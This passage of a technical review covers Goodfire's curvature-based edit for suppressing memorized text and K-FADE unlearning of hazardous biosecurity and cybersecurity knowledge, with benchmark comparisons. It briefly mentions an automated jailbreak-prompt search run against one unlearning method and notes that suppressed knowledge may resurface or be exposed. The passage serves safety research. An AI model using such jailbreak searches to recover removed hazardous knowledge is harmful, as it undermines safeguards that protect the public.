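| Goodfire's edit | 6.6 tokens | 13.3 tokens | 2.0 |
| SVD | 6.3 tokens | 12.8 tokens | 2.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 tokens | 9.8 tokens | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent (2024 results) | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 1.8 |
| Sparse fine-tuning (2024 results) | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 1.6 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the newer methods are more robust, because the match grew by only 5 to 7 tokens, compared with 13 to 16 for the older ones. The newer methods do leave much less text to extract in either case. In proportion, though, moving the prompt undid at least as much of their effect as it did for the older methods. It doubled the length of text recovered, which suggests the edited model still holds more of these passages than can be extracted with the standard prompts.

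### Wrong labels in an image classifier

It is hard to say what a language model should produce once it has forgotten a passage. This is easier for a model trained on mislabeled images, because each image also has a correct label. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They then edited the first and last feed-forward blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature.

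| Network | Gives the memorized wrong label | Gives the correct label instead | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Goodfire's edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The edited network gave the correct label to about two-thirds of the images whose wrong labels it had been trained to produce. This is better evidence than a drop in recitation, because a network that had never seen the wrong labels would also classify many of these images correctly. Accuracy on new images also improved. A network trained on ImageNet without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

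Goodfire's edit works on a network that has already been trained, unlike the method Maini and colleagues used to raise a classifier's test accuracy. Removing a memorized random label helps because the label contradicts what else the network has learned about the image. But hazardous knowledge is true and fits with the rest of what a model has learned about biology or computing, so there is no reason to expect that removing it would improve performance elsewhere.

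### How much does curvature contribute?

SVD is the most important comparison for the paper's central claim because it doesn't use the loss at all. The larger language model recited 17.5% of the quotations after the SVD edit and 16.1% after the curvature-based edit, a difference of about seven quotations out of 512, which could be chance. The SVD edit also gave slightly lower perplexity, and it changed only one layer, mainly by deleting the weaker half of the gate projection's components.

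Curvature made more difference in other comparisons. When near-copies counted as recitation, the gap on the larger model was wider, with a recitation rate of 30.4% after SVD and 23.8% after the curvature-based edit. On the smaller model, SVD left 39.6% of quotations intact and the curvature-based edit left 27.7%, at similar perplexity. In the image classifier, both methods removed the wrong labels equally well, but the curvature-based edit recovered more correct labels and improved accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for SVD.

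Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest components of a weight matrix may line up with the directions of high curvature. If so, SVD would approximate their method with less compute. They did not test this alignment directly. Another possibility is that recitation is easy to disrupt, because a model has to predict dozens of tokens in a row correctly. At 98% accuracy per token, with independent errors, it would complete a 48-token passage only 38% of the time.

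Evidence from attention heads fits the second explanation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that contributed little to performance on a benchmark, without using curvature. This substantially reduced recitation and in several cases improved performance on that benchmark. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced recitation further. In one test, GPT-2-XL still recited 473 memorized sequences after targeted removal and 330 after random removal, but random removal severely damaged its general language ability.

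The useful measure of a method is how much recitation falls for a given amount of damage to everything else, because a fall in recitation alone is not evidence that the method has located memorized content. Merullo and colleagues tuned the three methods to reach similar perplexities, so their comparison with BalancedSubnet on unseen quotations is fairly convincing. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the edit works in the larger language model because of curvature.

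### Labels, settings and what stays in the weights

Calculating curvature requires no examples of memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose the edit's settings. They tested different groups of up to three layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%. Goodfire's plain-language explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that future versions might choose settings from statistics of the training data alone. Examples of recitation are fairly easy to get, because researchers can find memorized passages automatically if the training data is available. A developer who wanted to remove hazardous knowledge would need examples of that knowledge to tune the edit.

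Even with such examples, the edit offers few ways to target a topic. The developer can choose the layers, the threshold and the text used to measure curvature. Leaving virology papers out of that text would lower the measured curvature of directions used mainly for virology, so the edit might delete them. It would also delete every other direction that ranks equally low. Goodfire describes the method as "not yet mature" and says it can be heavy-handed and may miss some memorized examples.

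The edit also does more than train a model to avoid certain outputs, because it sets coefficients to zero, and nobody could recover them from the edited matrices alone. But the other matrices are unchanged and may contain enough information to reproduce the same text. Maini and colleagues found similar redundancy when they reset single layers of an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed memorized content, and they expect it would tend to resurface after further training.

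### Tests by other researchers

Bernstein and colleagues carried out the closest thing to an independent replication, though on much smaller networks. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer, so K-FAC's errors could not affect the result. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. Keeping only about the top 45 Fisher directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as they kept more directions.

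A second experiment gave wrong labels to 10% of real photographs, and the result depended on which images were used to measure curvature. With only correctly labeled images, the top directions across the whole network favored the true labels. With a sample of all the training images, including the mislabeled ones, this held only in some layers. Goodfire's 20 million tokens came from the model's training data, so they may have included memorized text. The finding suggests that a cleaner sample could improve the edit, and that anyone using it against hazardous knowledge should keep hazardous text out of the sample, which requires being able to recognize that text.

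Bernstein and colleagues also tested small transformers trained to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at it as they memorized the training rules. Deleting flat directions from the feed-forward part of the second block recovered about half of the lost ability, while the same edit anywhere else in the network only made performance worse. This suggests that memorization was concentrated in one place, but the researchers had to try each part to find it.

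A public attempt to replicate the experiment on language models consists only of a plan and code, with no results of its own. In *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, the Hugging Face user omrifahn planned to repeat the experiment on a 1-billion-weight OLMo model and compare two ways of ranking directions. One is Goodfire's λ_i μ_j, and the other multiplies this by the squared coefficient, C_ij², which gives the same ranking as Optimal Brain Damage's formula. The figures that *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* lists as expected come from Merullo and colleagues.

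The two rankings would be worth comparing because they could have opposite effects on memorized text. Including the coefficient should raise the average loss less, as in the table with four directions. But a large coefficient along a flat direction means that the matrix makes heavy use of a direction that matters little to most text, as one might expect where a model has memorized something rare. Goodfire's ranking would delete that direction, while the ranking with the coefficient might keep it.

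Deleting flat directions does not let anyone choose which examples a network forgets, so Bernstein and colleagues stress that it differs from unlearning. They also tried a targeted version, computing the Fisher matrix for one image and deleting its sharpest directions. When the image was a mislabeled photograph, the network then gave it the true label more often than the wrong one, with almost no effect on other images. With a noise image, deleting nine directions lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100.0% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell by less than one percentage point. The network evidently used some of the same directions to memorize different noise images, so deleting the directions for one image damaged its memory of many others.

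## What Goodfire's edit does to facts, arithmetic and reasoning

Goodfire's edit deletes flat directions regardless of what the model uses them for, so it can damage abilities other than recitation. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model on a wide range of benchmarks. The model reasoned about as well as before, but it recalled fewer facts and made many more mistakes in arithmetic.

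### Which abilities survive

Merullo and colleagues compared questions that a model must answer from memory with questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Their mathematics tests included school word problems and two-digit sums. Their reasoning tests included true-or-false logic and an invented language whose rules appear in the prompt. For each kind of task, the table shows the range of results as a share of the unedited model's score, then the scores on one example.

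| Kind of task | Share of score kept | Example | Original | Goodfire's edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
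| Recitation | 3–16% | Historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |

The gain on Boolean expressions is only 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be chance. The result for reasoning as a whole is more convincing. The average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, and two tasks that involve numbers account for about 60% of the net loss. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic. The other 25 tasks lost an average of about one percentage point.

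BalancedSubnet, the method that uses a forget set, kept 97% of the original score on PopQA and 90% on GSM8K. A developer can therefore stop a model from reciting chosen passages without removing many facts. But BalancedSubnet left most of the famous quotations intact, so it may have had milder side effects partly because it removed less.

Merullo and colleagues did not report how the SVD edit affected facts, arithmetic or reasoning. That edit reduced recitation almost as well without using curvature, so the comparison would show how much curvature matters here. Jin and colleagues had already found that ordinary pruning makes a model lose facts before it loses the ability to use a supplied passage. The same order might therefore appear after many kinds of damage to the weights.

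### Predicting the damage from activations

Merullo and colleagues could partly predict which tasks the edit would harm from the unedited model. They ran this model on each task's questions and recorded the activations entering the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25, which the edit changes. They then measured how strongly these activations pointed along the steepest 10% and the flattest 50% of directions, and compared the results with those for memorized passages and ordinary text.

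The model used the flat directions less on tasks where its scores held up after the edit. Memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA's elementary science questions did when each came with the relevant fact. Activations on Boolean expressions were also closer to those on ordinary text than to those on memorized passages. Two-digit sums and TriviaQA questions asked without an article activated the flat directions more, as memorized passages do, and scores on both dropped.

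This is because deleting a weight component uvᵀ changes the layer's output most for inputs that contain a lot of the pattern v. However, a large change in a layer's output may not change the answer. Merullo and colleagues plotted only four tasks and judged the match by eye, so their results suggest a link but are not enough to predict the loss on a new task.

### Correct reasoning with a wrong sum

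In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find how many sheep the three cities have together. The original model calculates that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model writes the same explanation word for word but gives the total as 220.

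Merullo and colleagues note that not all pairs of answers are this similar, but the benchmark scores fit the example. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the edited model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Scores also fell in physics, chemistry and business, where many questions require calculation, while the psychology score rose slightly.

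Goodfire's example of improved reasoning is much weaker. The expression "False or not (True) and False" is false. The original model answers "True" and the edited model answers "False". But the edited model groups the terms in the wrong order and also evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, when it is false. The two mistakes happen to lead to the right answer. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as a success, so the small gains in logic are not good evidence that the edit improves reasoning.

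### Common facts and rare facts

The edit harms recall of the rarest kinds of facts far more than recall of the most common kinds. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, and overall accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy on the most common relations, such as countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers, changed by only a few percentage points in either direction. Among the rarest relations, for example, accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value.

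This is what one would expect if the edit deletes directions that few texts use. Popular quotations may survive the edit for the same reason.

However, the measure of frequency is indirect. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations using an earlier study of OLMo-1, which had different training data. That study ranked relations by how readily the model represents them in a simple linear form, which tends to correlate with frequency. The relations also differ in other ways; for example, companies change chief executives, so the training text may contain several names for one company. A better test would count how often each fact appears in OLMo-2's public training data and compare common and rare facts within a single relation.

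### Why does arithmetic suffer?

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) measured the unedited model's accuracy on simple sums at 99.0% for addition and 99.5% for subtraction. Merullo and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the edit damages arithmetic but not logic.

The model may have memorized the sums, since there are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, few enough for a large model to store. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that models reason more accurately about numbers that appeared more often in their training data. Memorization would explain this, but so would a general method that a model had practiced more on common numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* found that models process different digit positions along separate pathways, which is evidence against a simple lookup table of whole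 sums.

Another possibility is that the model combines many narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models by replacing the activation of one neuron at a time with its value from a different problem. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. In the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem, and 158 becomes the most likely answer because many of them raise its probability. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Each rule applies to only some problems, so its directions could easily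 have low average curvature.

The third explanation is that arithmetic depends on a precise mechanism that most text doesn't need. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models represent a number *a* by its position on several circles and on a straight line that tracks its overall size. On a circle with period *T*, the number sits at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

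Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°. That is the angle for 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the circle with period 100 gives its approximate size. When Kantamneni and Tegmark deleted these circles and the line from the model's activations, its addition got worse by about as much as when they deleted the activations entirely.

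More recent work supports a compact, reusable mechanism, at least in one model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the paper on Goodfire's edit, identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that add numbers using such circles. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer left it at 86%. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts the result to February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that training encourages this reuse because a model has a limited number of parameters.

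The account is incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the circles tenfold to control the model's answers reliably. It also overlaps with Nikankin and colleagues' explanation. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum is odd follows a narrow rule and also marks a position on the circle with period 2.

If OLMo-2 has a similar mechanism, arithmetic generalizes but still has low average curvature, because most of the text used to measure curvature contains no sums. The edit would then delete rarely used directions, whether or not they hold anything memorized. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open, but the model's errors could help to answer it. If the model had memorized its sums, the edit should reduce accuracy most on rare pairs of numbers, while damage to one of the circles should produce answers that are wrong in a regular way, such as by a multiple of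 10.

The edit may also have left the calculation intact. Llama-3.1-8B adds in layer 18 of 32. OLMo-2 also has 32 layers, and the edit changes only layers 23 to 25. If OLMo-2 adds at a similar depth, the edited model might still compute 260 internally but fail to turn it into the right token. Feucht and colleagues found that when the unedited Llama model answered month questions wrongly, it had often computed the correct sum.

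### When useful directions look like noise

Bernstein and colleagues show mathematically how an edit based on curvature can delete useful information along with memorized noise. In their simplified linear model, each input has r informative features and d random ones. Some training labels are wrong, and the model uses the random features to memorize them. If one knows which features are random, deleting them after training always improves predictions on new data.

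An edit has to find them from the data. The random features have a variance of 1, and with n training examples an informative feature stands out from them only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d / (n − r))

If d is 100 and n − r is 400, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with a variance of 1.2 would blend in with the noise, and an edit that deletes low-variance directions would delete it too.

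Whether the edit is worth this loss depends on how many labels are wrong. Deleting some directions improved predictions when many labels were wrong, but only made them worse when few were. This could explain why Goodfire's edit improved an image classifier trained on 10% random labels but raised the perplexity of a language model, whose training text contains mostly correct facts and sums.

### Can curvature group weights that work together?

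Removing one subject would require knowing which weight components work together. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a 2026 experiment at Goodfire, tested whether curvature can identify these groups. It used 20 small networks that other researchers had already split into rank-one components, and the correct grouping of those components into mechanisms was known. Mayner kept the components fixed and changed only the similarity measure used to group them.

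Coactivation treats two components as similar if they matter for the same inputs. The Fisher measure compares their effects on the network's output, and K-FAC also accounts for their input activations. Mayner had predicted the Fisher measure would do best. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the known mechanisms and 0 is chance, coactivation scored 0.992, K-FAC 0.248 and Fisher −0.012.

K-FAC did contain some useful information. It was good for telling whether two components belonged together, and it scored 0.800 on one of the four families of networks. On a separate set of 27 artificial problems where coactivation did no better than chance, Fisher scored 0.361 and K-FAC scored 0.314.

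Mayner also compared the measures on a language model with 67 million parameters. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which the model completes with "her". With every other component switched off, the group selected by coactivation restored 99.9% of the model's preference for that word, compared with 0.1% for the group selected by K-FAC. Across the test prompts for pronouns and closing brackets, switching off the coactivation groups suppressed the right answer more than switching off the K-FAC groups did, but it also disturbed unrelated text more.

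This experiment tests how to group components, whereas Goodfire's edit ranks them by curvature and deletes those with the lowest. A poor result for grouping therefore does not contradict the finding that flat directions contribute to recitation. It does suggest that a developer looking for the components behind a particular subject should check which ones are active together, though nobody has shown that this works for hazardous knowledge either.

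### What to expect for hazardous knowledge

There appears to be no published test of Goodfire's edit on WMDP or any similar benchmark. Merullo and colleagues' appendices do not contain one, and Bernstein and colleagues' follow-up used only small networks and harmless data. The edit's effect on hazardous knowledge can therefore only be inferred.

Rare technical facts will probably be among the first things the edit removes, as the names of chief executives were. An obscure detail from a few papers on growing a virus is likely to depend on directions that most text doesn't use. But because the edit responds to how rare knowledge is, not how dangerous it is, a technique that appears in thousands of papers may survive even if it is more useful to an attacker.

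For the same reason, the edit should remove harmless rare facts just as readily. Without a forget set, it can't remove a fact about a toxin and keep an equally rare fact about a medieval treaty. The model would become less reliable for a doctor asking about an uncommon disease or a historian asking about a minor official.

The closest existing evidence, from MMLU-Pro, suggests that the edit would only slightly lower scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. The edit reduced the model's score from 47.8% to 45.3% in biology and from 34.5% to 30.1% in health, whereas RMU more than halved Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The edit lowered the chemistry score proportionally more, from 16.3% to 12.0%, though this may reflect lost arithmetic. It did not lower the computer science score. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that cybersecurity makes up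 54% of WMDP's questions, so the edit might have almost no effect on more than half of the benchmark. This comparison is rough, because MMLU-Pro tests general academic knowledge and WMDP's questions are more specialized.

Multiple-choice scores could also understate how much knowledge the edit removes. On OpenBookQA, which is multiple-choice, the edited model scored 80.0% without the supplied facts, compared with 80.4% before the edit. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, accuracy without an article fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. The two tests cover different facts, so the format may not explain the gap. But a model might still recognize the right answer to a WMDP question after losing the ability to produce it without seeing the options.

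The edit should leave most of the danger that comes from reasoning over supplied documents, because the edited model kept at least 93% of its score on questions that came with a source. Someone who has a relevant paper, or who connects the model to a search engine, could still use it to explain a method or compare two procedures. The model would be more likely to get calculations wrong, but giving it a calculator would fix that.

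Goodfire suggests that developers might apply the edit and then train a few useful abilities back in. That seems practical for arithmetic, because a program can generate any number of sums. Restoring harmless rare facts would be harder, because developers would have to choose which of a vast number to include. The extra training might also bring back some hazardous facts. Merullo and colleagues expect memorized content to resurface when a model trains further.

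## K-FADE: suppressing hazardous knowledge with Gauss-Newton steps

K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) can target a particular subject, unlike Goodfire's edit, which deletes every direction that ordinary text uses little. McKinney and colleagues published it in February 2026 and tested it on WMDP. K-FADE uses the loss on a forget set to determine which way to move the weights, and curvature measured on a retain set to determine how far they can move in each direction without changing the model's other behavior.

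K-FADE is for developers who find that a model produces unwanted content and have examples of it. It is not meant for cases where people withdraw consent for the use of their data. The developer may then have to make the model forget the data even if the model gets worse, whereas K-FADE treats the model's usefulness as a constraint.

### Deriving the step

The developer wants to raise the loss on the forget set as much as possible while keeping the change in the model's outputs on the retain set below a limit. Earlier methods such as gradient difference combine the two aims as competing losses and take many small training steps. They estimate each step's side effects from a small batch of retained text, and the developer has to tune the balance between the losses. K-FADE instead includes the limit on output changes in the calculation of the step.

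Let d be the change to the weights, g_f the gradient of the forget-set loss, and F the Fisher matrix computed on the retain set. (McKinney and colleagues use the name Gauss-Newton and the letter G for this matrix.) Two approximations make the problem solvable. For a small step, the forget-set loss rises by about g_f·d, and the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the retain set is about ½dᵀFd. The divergence has no first-order term because it is zero when d is zero and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum. The problem becomes

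maximize g_f·d, subject to dᵀFd ≤ ε²

The best step uses the whole allowance, since a longer step in a helpful direction always raises the forget-set loss further. With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the solution satisfies g_f = μFd, so d is proportional to F⁻¹g_f. Choosing μ to meet the limit exactly gives

d = ε F⁻¹g_f / √(g_fᵀF⁻¹g_f)

This is a Gauss-Newton step in the direction that increases the forget-set loss. Influence functions give an update in the same direction for removing data, but here the step follows from a limit on output changes and needs no assumption about how the model was trained.

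To see what dividing by curvature does, suppose the gradient of the forget-set loss is 1 along each of the four directions in the example. The table compares the Gauss-Newton step with a plain gradient step, which ignores curvature, when both change the retained outputs by the same estimated amount.

| Direction | Curvature on retain set | Gauss-Newton step | Plain gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
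| u₁ with v₁ | 8 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| u₁ with v₂ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u₂ with v₁ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u₂ with v₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The Gauss-Newton step is 16 times as long in the flattest direction as in the steepest. Both steps have an estimated KL divergence of 1.56, but the first raises the forget-set loss by 3.125 and the second by only 2. (Steps this long would break the approximations. Shrinking both by the same factor leaves the ratio between the two gains unchanged.)

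K-FADE leaves a flat direction unchanged if the forget-set gradient along it is zero, whereas Goodfire's edit would delete the last three directions regardless of their function.

### From the formula to an algorithm

K-FADE applies the formula to the feed-forward layers of a transformer, in particular the up and down projections, the matrices that widen and narrow the layer's activations. It works in rounds:

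1. Divide the forget set into as many parts as there will be steps.
2. Run the current model on the retain set and estimate F with K-FAC or EK-FAC.
3. Compute the gradient of the forget-set loss on one part of the forget set.
4. Multiply this gradient by the inverse of F, scale the result and add it to the weights.
5. Repeat from the second stage with the next part, estimating the curvature again at the new weights.

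K-FAC makes the inverse practical to compute because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of its factors' inverses. For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 14,000 outputs, K-FAC inverts one matrix with 4,000 rows and another with 14,000, instead of one with 56 million.

Some directions have almost no curvature on the retain set, and dividing by a number near zero would produce a very large step. K-FADE therefore adds a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue. In the example, a λ of 0.5 would cut the ratio between the longest and shortest steps from 16 to 8.5. Damping also guards against estimation errors, since a direction may look flat only because the sample of retained text was too small to show that the model uses it.

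The scaling in the fourth stage divides by √(g_fᵀF⁻¹g_f), as in the derivation. If the approximations held exactly, a step of size α would then change the retained outputs by ½α², however large the gradient was. Without this scaling, changing the damping would also change the length of the step. The scaling let McKinney and colleagues use the same α for several steps in a row without tuning each one.

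For hazardous knowledge, K-FADE replaces cross-entropy on the forget set with a margin loss. If p is the probability the model gives the actual next token, cross-entropy is −log p and the margin loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). When p is 0.99, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to that token's raw output is only 0.01 in size, so a well-known fact would contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The margin loss has a slope of size 1 at any probability. McKinney and colleagues found it more effective than cross-entropy for output suppression, especially over many steps. They kept cross-entropy, the loss used in training, where the aim was to imitate retraining.

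K-FADE measures curvature on the retain set alone. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 0.1 on the retain set and 10 on the forget set. Mixing the two sets equally would raise its curvature from 0.1 to 5.05 and make the step along it about 50 times shorter, although K-FADE should change exactly this kind of direction. Theory for linear models supports leaving the forget set out, and including it generally reduced specificity in the experiments.

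### The comparison with RMU and ELM

McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE with two methods that do not use curvature, RMU and ELM. RMU turns a layer's activations on hazardous text into noise. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) designed ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) to make a model write about a hazardous topic as a novice would.

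ELM runs the original model on a hazardous document three times: once without a prefix, once after a prefix describing the writer as an expert in the subject, and once after a prefix describing a novice. It multiplies each next token's probability in the run without a prefix by

(probability after the novice prefix / probability after the expert prefix)^η

and rescales the results to add up to 1. With η = 1, a token with a probability of 0.4 after the expert prefix and 0.1 after the novice prefix would have its probability cut to a quarter before rescaling. ELM then trains low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the model's early layers, to reproduce these altered probabilities. A second loss keeps the model's predictions on retained text the same, and smaller models need a third to keep their writing fluent.

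All three methods started from Zephyr-7B. K-FADE took eight steps with EK-FAC and changed only layers 3 to 6. The first four steps targeted biology, with 2,500 passages from the forget set per step and 4,000 passages of Wikitext as the retain set. The other four targeted cybersecurity and added 4,000 passages of harmless computing text to the retain set. Each passage was 512 tokens long, so the smaller retain set contained about 2 million tokens. The whole experiment ran on one H100 GPU.

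To measure specificity, McKinney and colleagues had the original model answer 30,000 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests to an assistant. They then calculated how far each unlearned model's token probabilities diverged from the original's on those answers. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence per token |
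|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods suppress hazardous answers equally well, since the differences on WMDP are smaller than the standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points. RMU and K-FADE are also too close to separate on MMLU. K-FADE is clearly better on KL divergence, which is 45% lower than RMU's, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.024 to 0.035 for K-FADE, 0.044 to 0.061 for RMU).

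This comparison somewhat favors K-FADE because it limits KL divergence directly, while RMU limits changes in activations. But K-FADE's curvature estimate used only encyclopedia articles and text about computing, not the Alpaca instructions. The model's behavior on chat requests still stayed stable, which is good evidence that the estimate generalizes beyond the text used to compute it.

The MT-Bench scores are less reliable. Gandikota and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, gave RMU 7.2 and ELM 7.1, the reverse of the order here. Results on one model also may not carry over to others. When Gandikota and colleagues tested RMU on Llama-3-8B, it lowered biosecurity accuracy only from 71.2% to 49.4%, and MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. ELM worked on models with up to 70 billion weights, whereas the WMDP results for K-FADE come from one 7-billion-weight model. They also attacked ELM with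 an automated search for jailbreak prompts, which had not succeeded after 5,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues report no such attack on K-FADE.

### Where the output turns to gibberish

A low average KL divergence can hide severe damage to a few answers. McKinney and colleagues looked at the Alpaca answers that each method changed most. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, the original model explains attachment, penetration and uncoating, but after K-FADE it repeats the fragment "Ant", mixed with brackets. The KL divergence on this answer was 17.76 per token, about 600 times the average.

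K-FADE also broke the model's answers to two other harmless requests. One was for a scientific statement about a mutant peptide, and the other was for a comparison of two DNA sequences, one of them from a human hemoglobin gene. The model answered both with strings of word fragments and brackets.

The three methods fail on different kinds of requests. RMU's worst failures came on requests to summarize short passages about smallpox, Ebola and the coronavirus, where the model sometimes produced little besides blank lines. K-FADE's worst failures were concentrated more in cell biology, virology and genetics than in particular diseases, which McKinney and colleagues attribute to its forget set of virology papers. ELM changed nearly all answers a little and had fewer extreme failures, but it damaged programming ability. For example, when asked to find the entry point of a five-line C program, the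 model responded with a fun fact about an astronomer.

The choice of retain set probably contributed to K-FADE's failures. For the biology steps, it contained only Wikipedia articles, few of which discuss peptides or DNA sequences. The measured curvature would then be low along directions that serve ordinary cell biology. The gradient from virology papers would point along many of these directions, so the formula would produce long steps there. Adding harmless biology papers to the retain set should raise the measured curvature along these directions, but it would probably also protect some hazardous knowledge, because harmless and hazardous biology share vocabulary, methods and concepts. Li and colleagues had already found that retain text close to the forget set made RMU less effective.

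This damage would matter to real users. A student who asked how a virus enters a cell, a topic in school biology, would get nothing useful from the unlearned model. An attacker could also use the gibberish to identify which subjects the developer tried to suppress. MMLU detects little of this damage, partly because a multiple-choice test does not require the model to write anything.

### Forgetting invented authors

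On WMDP, an unlearned model can't be compared with one trained without the hazardous data, because nobody knows what that model would have produced. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that makes this comparison possible, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. The benchmark consists of 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each one's birthplace, parents, books and so on. A model is fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The pretraining data contains nothing about these fictional authors, so a copy of the model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones, called the retain model, shows what successful removal would look like.

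Maini and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the retain model. For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate a truth ratio by dividing the average length-adjusted probability of several false answers by that of a paraphrased correct answer. This detects when a model no longer states a fact but still assigns it a higher probability than the alternatives. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the two models' truth ratios across the forget set. The test's p-value, called "forget quality", is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found almost no difference.

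They also measure model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine scores on questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. One very low score therefore pulls the whole measure down. None of the early methods they tried did well. When they used these methods to make Llama-2-7B forget just two authors, forget quality never exceeded 0.01.

McKinney and colleagues used one K-FAC step with cross-entropy on the same model. The strongest competing method was SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization. The table shows the results for forgetting 20 authors. The last three columns show how closely the model's answers match the reference answers, where 1 is a complete match.

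| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Retained authors | Real authors | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| SOUL with gradient difference | Below 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

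K-FADE was the only method here whose truth ratios did not differ significantly from the retain model's. When there were ten authors to forget, SimNPO came closer to K-FADE, with a forget quality of 0.63 against 0.87. These are best cases, because McKinney and colleagues report each method's run with the highest product of forget quality and utility.

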